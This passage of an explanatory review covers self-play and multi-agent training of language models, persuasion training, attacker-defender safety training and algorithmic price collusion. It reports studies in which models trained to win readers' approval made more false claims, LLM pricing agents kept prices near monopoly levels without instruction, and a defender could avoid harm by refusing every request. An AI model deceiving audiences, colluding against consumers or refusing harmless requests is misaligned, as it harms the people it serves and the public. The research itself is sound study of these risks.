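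An equilibrium policy of the two-policy game can still never give a large minority of users the answer they prefer. If 51% of users prefer answer A and the rest prefer answer B, the equilibrium policy always answers A. Showing users several of its answers doesn't help, because they will all be A. A rival that answers B still wins 49% of the time.

Cai and Zheng first proposed a game in January 2026 for the situation where a model draws k answers from the same policy and the user picks a favourite. The game has k + 1 players. Each player supplies one answer, and its payoff is the probability that the user prefers that answer to all the others.

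The main guarantee is that k answers drawn from the equilibrium policy win or tie against any single rival answer with probability at least k/(k + 1). That is 67% for two answers and 90% for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general. The proof uses an equilibrium in which all k + 1 players have the same policy, which always exists. Their answers are interchangeable, so each has at most a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the user's sole favourite. No other policy can do better against the remaining k answers, so a rival answer also has at most that chance of beating them all.

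In the 51–49 example, suppose the model shows two answers and chooses each by tossing a fair coin. A rival that always answers B wins only if both of the model's answers are A and the user prefers B, which happens about 12% of the time. A rival that always answers A wins about 13% of the time. The model therefore wins or ties at least 87% of the time, compared with 51% if it shows two copies of A.

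The variety is a disadvantage for users who see only one answer. If a developer trains a policy to show four answers but the product shows one, the guaranteed win rate falls to 20%, while a policy from the two-player game guarantees 50%. The guarantee for several answers also assumes that users read all of them and pick their true favourite, but many won't, and an automatic selector could make mistakes.

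The equilibrium is harder to learn than to define because, with more than two players, the payoffs no longer have the structure that makes low-regret learning converge to a Nash equilibrium. Cai and Zheng prove that if self-play by gradient steps converges, it converges to an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it will converge. They also prove that low-regret learners reach nearly the same win rate as the equilibrium if the developer stores every past policy, picks one at random for each prompt and draws all k answers from it. Storing many copies of a large model is expensive.

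The revision of 24 November 2026 partly removes this obstacle. It replaces the k + 1 players with two policies, one drawing k answers and the other drawing one or more. This game is zero-sum once a constant is subtracted, and although the two sides have different roles, their updates mirror each other when both start from the same policy. One model can therefore play both sides, and with exact COMAL updates its last policy converges to the best one. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the paper contains no experiments with language models.

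### SPIRAL: board games as reasoning practice

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having them play both sides of tic-tac-toe, three-card poker and a simple negotiation game. The rules decide the winner, so no human judge is needed, and the model always has an opponent at its own level. The study mainly tested whether the reasoning learned in these games would carry over to mathematics.

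One model plays both roles, and the prompt specifies which role it is playing. Before each move, the model writes its reasoning. At the end of the game, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. The algorithm then reinforces everything each side wrote according to how much better that side did than expected.

The expected result is a running average, kept separately for each game and role. Suppose a win at tic-tac-toe is worth 1 point and the first player averages 0.4 points a game. A win then counts as 0.6 better than expected for the first player and 1.4 better for the second, who averages −0.4. Without separate averages, the algorithm would reinforce moves just because they came from the favoured role. When the researchers removed this feature, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on reasoning tests fell.

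After training on all three games, Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, up from 34.0%. Its score on AMC-23, a set of competition problems, rose from 42.4% to 61.6%. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model averaged 39.7%. Training on poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, so the other two games added little.

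The gain depended heavily on the starting model. An 8-billion-parameter base model improved by 10.1 points, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, improved by only 2.0, and a model already trained on reasoning tasks improved by 1.4. Some of the larger gains may therefore come from skills that ordinary later training would also have taught, such as following the required format. The game results also suggest this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games, fewer than a player that moved at random. Over six games, the self-play model won 59.5% on average, only slightly more than the 57.6% won by an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

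Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against random opponents. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off below those of the self-play model. The self-play model kept winning 51–52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. The researchers take this as a sign that the challenge kept growing, but a policy that had stopped learning would also win about 50% of games against a recent version of itself, so the rising test scores are better evidence.

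### Rewarding the reasoning, and adding more games

A win doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it would be useful elsewhere. Knowing that a king beats a queen helps in poker but not in algebra. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used GPT-4 to score the reasoning in the games. The score for how abstract the reasoning was scaled the usual game reward, and the score for whether it deepened from turn to turn added a bonus or a penalty.

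Training the same 4-billion-parameter model that SPIRAL used doubled its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 10% to 20% and raised its AMC-23 score from 50% to 60%. Both tests are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain there amounts to three more correct answers. Removing the bonus for deepening reasoning lowered the AIME score by 6.7 percentage points, or two answers.

When Feng and colleagues ran the official SPIRAL code, the trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, below the untrained model's 50%. SPIRAL's developers had reported a gain of 19 points on the same test. Differences in hardware, settings or scoring could explain the discrepancy, but the size of SPIRAL's effect is uncertain, at least on that test. Both players can earn the added bonus at once, so the rewards no longer add up to zero and the theorems for zero-sum games no longer apply.

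Li, Zhang and colleagues tried more games instead in *GAMESMITH* (October 2026). A language model writes each new game inside a fixed template, so it can't alter the code that assigns rewards. A second model then writes its own version from the same description, and the program rejects the game if the two versions ever give different outcomes. This produced 26 new games. Together with SPIRAL's three, they have 336 variants.

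The student first learns to imitate the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, a larger model that plays these games against itself, and then trains by self-play. There are so many variants that each comes up too rarely for a reliable running average, so the expected result combines other recent games of the same variant with a prediction based on the whole collection. The table shows average scores on 13 reasoning tests.

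| Model | Before training | Imitation, non-game problems | Imitation, SPIRAL's games | Imitation, new collection | New collection plus self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For the smallest model, imitating the teacher accounted for 17.0 points of the gain and self-play for 2.4. Imitating the same games with the reasoning removed lowered its score to 28.8, so the gain from imitation depended on the teacher's written reasoning. Training on non-game problems worked nearly as well for three models and better for Mistral-Nemo, but it required correct answers that people had supplied. When self-play on the new games used SPIRAL's method of computing expected results, it added only 0.2 points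 for the smallest model and slightly hurt two others.

A language model may not need to play against itself to benefit from games. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks to play board games well through self-play and search, then turned the search records into written explanations of why one move was better than another. Qwen3-4B-Base trained on these explanations without any self-play of its own. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, and its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%.

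### Skill or equilibrium?

SPIRAL reports win rates and test scores, and a model can improve on both while remaining easy to exploit. Exploitability would be simple to measure in three-card poker, which has only 12 information sets. A tester could sample the model's choice many times at each one and compute a best response to the resulting frequencies.

The closest evidence comes from *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, May 2026), which tested whether Qwen3.5-9B could find equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games presented as payoff tables. The model succeeded on a game if at least one of its four attempts had an exploitability below 10% of the range of payoffs. It succeeded on all the famous textbook games. On unnamed games with random payoffs, it succeeded in 34% of those with two actions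 per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

A player who picks the action with the best worst-case payoff would have succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28% of these games. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut the model's success on the smallest games from 34% to 10%. This suggests the model was recalling known answers instead of computing new ones.

Nie and colleagues then trained the model on games with two or three actions and tested it on larger ones. Copies that learned from a solver's answers succeeded in 61% of games with five actions. Copies that received only a reward for low exploitability averaged 37%, but the three training runs ranged from 14% to 58%. When only the first attempt counted, the averages were 33% and 21%. Copies trained either way almost always failed on games with 12 actions, although they usually solved a small game hidden among useless extra actions.

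The study also found that self-play can fail completely if the program scores the same answer once as the first player's strategy and once as the second player's, then puts both scores in the same group average. In a zero-sum game the two scores are opposite, so the updates cancel and the model learns nothing about strategy. SPIRAL avoids this by having the model choose its moves separately in each role and by keeping a separate average for each role.

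Nie and colleagues did not test models trained by SPIRAL or its successors, so the question remains partly open. Their model also had to answer in a strict format. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, met that format in only 8% of attempts, so its near-zero score is weak evidence about its reasoning. A current frontier model that can run code could solve any of these tables with a linear program. For small models, though, the evidence suggests that self-play improves skill rather than bringing play close to equilibrium. This need not worry a developer who only wants better mathematics, because a habit of checking cases or computing expected values can be useful even if the model bluffs too often.

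### Training to win an audience

Winning these games is harmless. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that win by persuading people. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, political campaign statements and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and GPT-4o mini simulated 20 readers with different life stories, who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

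The instructions told the models to stay truthful and keep to the source material. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for the second method:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False claims before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
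| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six cases. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. In another, a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The largest relative increase, 189% for Qwen on social media, came with the largest gain in popularity. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements.

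The abstract's pairing of a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing can mislead, because the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point sales gain raised deception by 5.7%, while the other raised sales by 5.9 points and deception by 14.0%. The absolute rates are also low. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about nine in 1,024 to about 13.

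El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Popularity, populism and misleading sales claims still increased. False claims in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect therefore seems real for some kinds of misconduct but depends on who is judging.

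Real people also preferred the trained model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). That test covered only one model and one task. The readers in training could not look up facts, whereas real customers sometimes can, and might punish a seller for lying. However, customers often discover a lie only after they have paid.

The study can't separate the effect of competition from that of seeking approval, because it rewarded messages for beating others from the same model and didn't test a model trained on readers' ratings of single messages. In the earlier example of two sales assistants, only the one with a rival had a reason to exaggerate. In this study's setting, a model without rivals might exaggerate too if its reward depended on whether customers bought anything. Competition does affect who benefits, since a seller gains customers by being the only one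 to use a model trained in competition. If all sellers use one, they return to equal shares and the extra false claims remain.

### Attackers and defenders

Self-play can also make a model safer if one side's job is to find the other's failures. An attacker writes requests meant to draw out a harmful answer, a defender responds, and a judge decides whether the response was harmful. The attacker gains what the defender loses. Two of SPIRAL's developers, Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, worked with others on a version of this idea in *Chasing moving targets with online self-play reinforcement learning for safer language models* (2025). The method is attractive because the attacker, unlike a fixed list of attacks, keeps changing as the defender improves.

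As in debate, the game is zero-sum, so no attacker can push an equilibrium defender's average rate of harmful answers above the value of the game. But a defender can bring that rate to zero by refusing every request, so developers must also penalise it for refusing harmless ones.

Suppose the attacker can send either a harmful request or a harmless one that looks the same, and the defender's payoffs are:

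| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | −4 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | −1 |

In equilibrium, the attacker sends the harmful request 20% of the time and the defender refuses 80% of the time, for an average payoff of −0.8. Suppose that among real users only one such request in 1,000 is harmful. Always answering would then lose only 0.004 on average, while the equilibrium policy would still lose 0.8 because it refuses most harmless requests. But always answering would leave the model open to anyone who did attack it. The equilibrium policy prepares only for the worst opponent, so the designer has to decide how much to prepare for the usual one as well.

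The guarantee also covers only harms the judge can recognise, so training doesn't discourage the defender from causing subtler harms that the judge misses. The guarantee also requires the attacker in training to find the best attacks available. As in the Go experiments, a falling success rate may only mean that the attacker is failing to find attacks that would work. Testers should therefore also train new attackers against the finished defender, preferably ones that don't share its weights and blind spots.

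## Pricing algorithms in simulations and in real markets

Self-interested learning agents already set prices for separate owners, and researchers can measure some of the effects. In a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, more than a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Many petrol stations and landlords also use pricing software.

Whether an equilibrium is good depends on whose objective counts. Suppose the two agents in the shared-resource example are firms choosing how much to produce. The price is then 4 in equilibrium and 6 if both firms restrict output to maximise their joint profit. The restraint that gave two fishing companies their best joint outcome is a cartel when two sellers practise it. It raises the firms' total profit by only 4 and reduces the buyers' surplus (what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid) from 32 to 18.

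### Sellers that learn by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If the firms competed only once, each would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium, while a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. Each firm's program chooses among 15 prices in roughly this range and remembers only both firms' prices from the previous round.

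The programs use Q-learning. Each keeps a table with one entry for every combination of last round's two prices and its own next price, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the total discounted profit from choosing that price in that situation. After every round, the program updates one entry:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (this round's profit + 0.95 × best entry in the new situation).

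The main experiment used a learning rate α of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95. A program usually picks the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries a random one, doing so less often as training goes on. The programs can't communicate, start with no information about demand, and have no instruction to collude.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured profit on a scale from 0% for the one-round equilibrium to 100% for monopoly. The pairs averaged 85%, and other learning rates and amounts of exploration gave between 70% and 90%. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so charging about 1.78 is enough to reach 85%. The average fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, two sellers often colluded without talking, but three rarely did.

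### What happens after a price cut

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts, so high prices alone don't prove it. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues forced one program in each trained pair to cut its price for a single round.

When one program in a pair that had settled on 1.78 cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The program that had made the first cut then priced just above its rival. Both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds.

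When both firms charge 1.78, each earns 0.323 a round. A firm that makes the most profitable cut, to about 1.60, earns 0.355 for one round. If both firms then charge 1.54, it earns only 0.250 in the next round, so it loses more than twice what it gained. Over the whole episode, a cut lowered the firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and more than 95% of cuts were unprofitable.

A price of 1.78 isn't an equilibrium of the one-round game, where undercutting brings no response. In the repeated game, the threat of punishment can make that price an equilibrium, as in the folk theorem, even if the algorithms remember only the previous round.

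Calvano and colleagues also computed each program's best response to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the pairs, both programs were playing best responses in the situations that arose. On average, a program could have gained only 0.2% by switching to its best response. So the pairs were at or near a Nash equilibrium, though the programs rarely played best responses in every situation that could have arisen.

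None of the pairs learned to punish a price cut forever, unlike the players in the usual textbook examples. This makes sense for programs that experiment, because a random price cut would otherwise have trapped both in a price war.

### Strategy or incomplete learning?

A program that has not discovered a profitable price cut will also keep its price high. In 2008 Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning firms restricted output even when they had no memory and no concern for the future, and restricted it more than firms that had both. Since firms without memory can't punish rivals, incomplete learning is the more likely explanation of this result.

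Calvano and colleagues' programs behaved differently. Without memory, they earned only slightly more than the wide spacing of the available prices could explain. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 cut their profit gain from 85% to 16%, although the gain rose a little at still lower values, which the theory doesn't predict. Settings that produced harsher punishments also tended to produce higher profits.

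*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) adds a further test, based on collusion theory's prediction that high prices are harder to sustain when demand is temporarily high. At such times, a firm gains more by undercutting, and the punishment comes later, when demand may be back to normal. Q-learning programs reproduced the predicted price cycles by trial and error, which would be unlikely if they had merely failed to learn.

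The objection about speed is harder to answer. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning takes too long to reach collusive equilibria to be relevant to a firm. With mid-range settings, the pairs of algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about eight years at one price every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* also points out that the simulations commit competitors to the same algorithm from the same moment.

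Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. But their own results suggest a limit to training in simulations. When they matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that could still be tens of thousands of rounds.

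The simulations show that independent learners can reach a collusive equilibrium without anyone intending it, but they are much weaker evidence that Q-learning would do this in a real market.

### Language models as price-setters

A language model is trained before it enters a market, so it may not need years of practice there. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. In each round, a copy received its product's cost, up to 100 rounds of price and sales history, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority. They did not mention collusion or that its rival was a computer.

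The researchers compared two endings to these instructions. The first told the model to explore pricing strategies but to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. A third version changed the second to say that early profit is better than late profit. The table includes a later test with GPT-5.2. Prices and profits per firm are averages over the last 50 rounds.

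| Setting | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| One-round equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, first ending | Usually higher than with the second, sometimes above monopoly | Close to monopoly |
| GPT-4, second ending | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, early profit preferred | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, first ending | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.8 |

When Fish and colleagues asked whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, the model answered yes in all 20 trials with each of the first two endings, so knowledge doesn't explain the difference between them. The wording seems to have changed what the model focused on. Its notes had more about keeping prices steady with the first ending and more about undercutting with the second.

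To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. Both tests also erased the model's other notes, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. However, there were only 239 explicit mentions of price wars in more than 88,000 sentences.

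It is less clear that the high prices were an equilibrium. With the first ending, when a rival's price was 0.10 lower, a model's own price in the next round was only about 0.01 lower. With the second ending, the link was about a fifth as strong. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment. But taken at face value, a response this small would leave undercutting profitable in this market. The models might react more strongly to a large, sudden cut, as the Q-learning programs did.

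When one firm used the first ending and its rival the second, both still charged more than the one-round equilibrium price, but the firm with the second ending charged less and earned more. The instruction about early profit didn't change the model's pricing, which also doesn't fit the theory well, since impatient firms should find collusion harder. The model even mentioned price wars more often in its notes than before. It may keep prices high partly because its training data contain a lot of business advice against price wars, but nobody has established the cause.

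### Newer models and rivals that differ

The GPT-5.2 test, from February 2026, used a model released two years after the main experiment. Its average price was about 70% of the way from the one-round equilibrium to monopoly, but its average profit was only 43% of the way. It gained less from pricing above the competitive level than GPT-4 had with the same instructions. In other work, Fish and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models also tended to price above that level, to varying degrees.

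*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines how differences between sellers affect collusion. Identical, patient agents kept prices high, and a check with GPT-5-mini gave the same result. Differences between agents generally weakened collusion, but a difference in model size alone did not. It could even strengthen collusion, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The agents also responded to a plain instruction to avoid tacit collusion, which a developer can't give a Q-learning program.

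Sellers can also collude on things other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes 2024 experiments in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to make. Firms with a lasting memory could divide the market by specialising in different products, even with no way to communicate. Collusion may be easier when models can communicate. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models used the available communication channels to collude.

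These are all simulations, mostly with a few sellers and simple demand. The newest model tested is from early 2026, so the results don't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would set prices.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Stations there must report every price change to a public authority, so software can follow rivals' prices almost immediately. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) examines prices at every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

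The researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these three measures had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, for example by having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They reasoned that a brand's head office can make the software cheaper for its stations, and that its decision shouldn't depend on conditions at any one station.

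Margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, rose by about 9% after adoption. Stations without a competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. In markets with two stations, the results depended on how many of them adopted:

| Stations adopting | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | None |
| Both | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

This pattern is the strongest evidence that the software affected competition. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have benefited stations without rivals and stations in two-station markets whose rival had not adopted it.

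The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. By then, stations had become more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a rival's price increase. Assad and colleagues conclude that the algorithms had learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Assad's first working paper estimated the increase in two-station markets at 28%. In a summary of the version accepted for publication, Clark and Ershov (2023) give almost 40% for markets of two or three stations where all adopt. A talk announcement from MSI (2024) gives 30%. The accepted version uses four signs of adoption instead of three and classifies only about 20% of stations as adopters. In the article that Assad and colleagues published in 2024, margins in these small markets still rise only if every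 station adopts.

### What market data can't show

Nobody outside the companies has seen the algorithms that set these prices. The delay of a year is consistent with slow learning, but the Q-learning programs in the simulations would have taken much longer. A station that changed its price ten times a day would complete only about 3,650 rounds in a year, while the simulated programs needed hundreds of thousands. If the software did learn to collude, it must have learned much faster than those programs or used data from many stations. The delay might also have occurred because managers needed a year to trust the software, or because the supplier changed it.

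Two rival stations may have used the same software, since Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted a program from one supplier, a2i Systems. A shared supplier could soften competition through its product design, without two independent agents learning anything about each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which stations use which software, since supplier design and independent learning call for different rules.

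Stations did not adopt the software at random, and the brand-based method solves this only if the head office changed nothing else that affects margins. A brand that introduced new software might have told its stations to stop undercutting at the same time. The test for adoption also relies on pricing habits, including how quickly a station responds to rivals, so the estimated effect may be that of faster pricing in general, including fast pricing by people.

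Fast responses can raise prices without collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, shows this with a model based on online retailers, some of which can change prices more often than others and react automatically to rivals. Suppose, in the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, that one firm sets its price first and its rival's software always replies with the most profitable price for that round. The first firm does best by charging about 1.64, and the software replies with about 1.55. Neither firm punishes the other, but both prices are above 1.47 because the first firm knows that the software would respond to a lower price by lowering its own.

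Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang that extends the evidence beyond petrol. It found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, which could reflect weaker competition, better pricing by individual firms, or both. Algorithms might lower prices in some markets. If sellers' algorithms learn to bid less against each other for advertising, the sellers' costs fall, and some Amazon data are consistent with customers paying less as a result.

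### Lawsuits over shared software

Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices as such. Clark and Ershov therefore conclude that a firm doesn't break the law merely by independently adopting pricing software, even if the software colludes tacitly with a rival's. If firms used the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues, a court would find no agreement between them.

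The main American cases rest on a different theory. According to Fisher (2025), plaintiffs in housing, hotels and health insurance allege a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors gave private data to one software provider and accepted the prices it recommended. The best-known defendant is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Sethi (2026) reports in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that a RealPage executive, when asked about the software's role in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville, said, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly."

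A federal court has approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled also agreed to change their business practices. They deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The settlement therefore doesn't establish that the software raised rents, and it sets no precedent for algorithms that learn independently.

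Other cases continue. A group of states argues that RealPage's separate settlement with the federal government leaves their claims intact, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's suit.

Several economists propose that authorities examine the pricing rules of independent algorithms. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts could demand a firm's algorithm and run it in a simulation of its market. Clark and Ershov add that authorities could test algorithms before firms use them and flag any that keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, firms might have to prove that their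 algorithm had not contributed to an infringement.

American prosecutors have begun to warn companies about using software they don't understand. "'The model did it' is not compliance," Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in a May 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote. But a well-meaning seller may find it hard to check whether a model will collude. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it answered no, although GPT-4 had set prices near the monopoly level in their experiment. A better test is to let the model compete against a rival, force a price cut, and see how the model responds.
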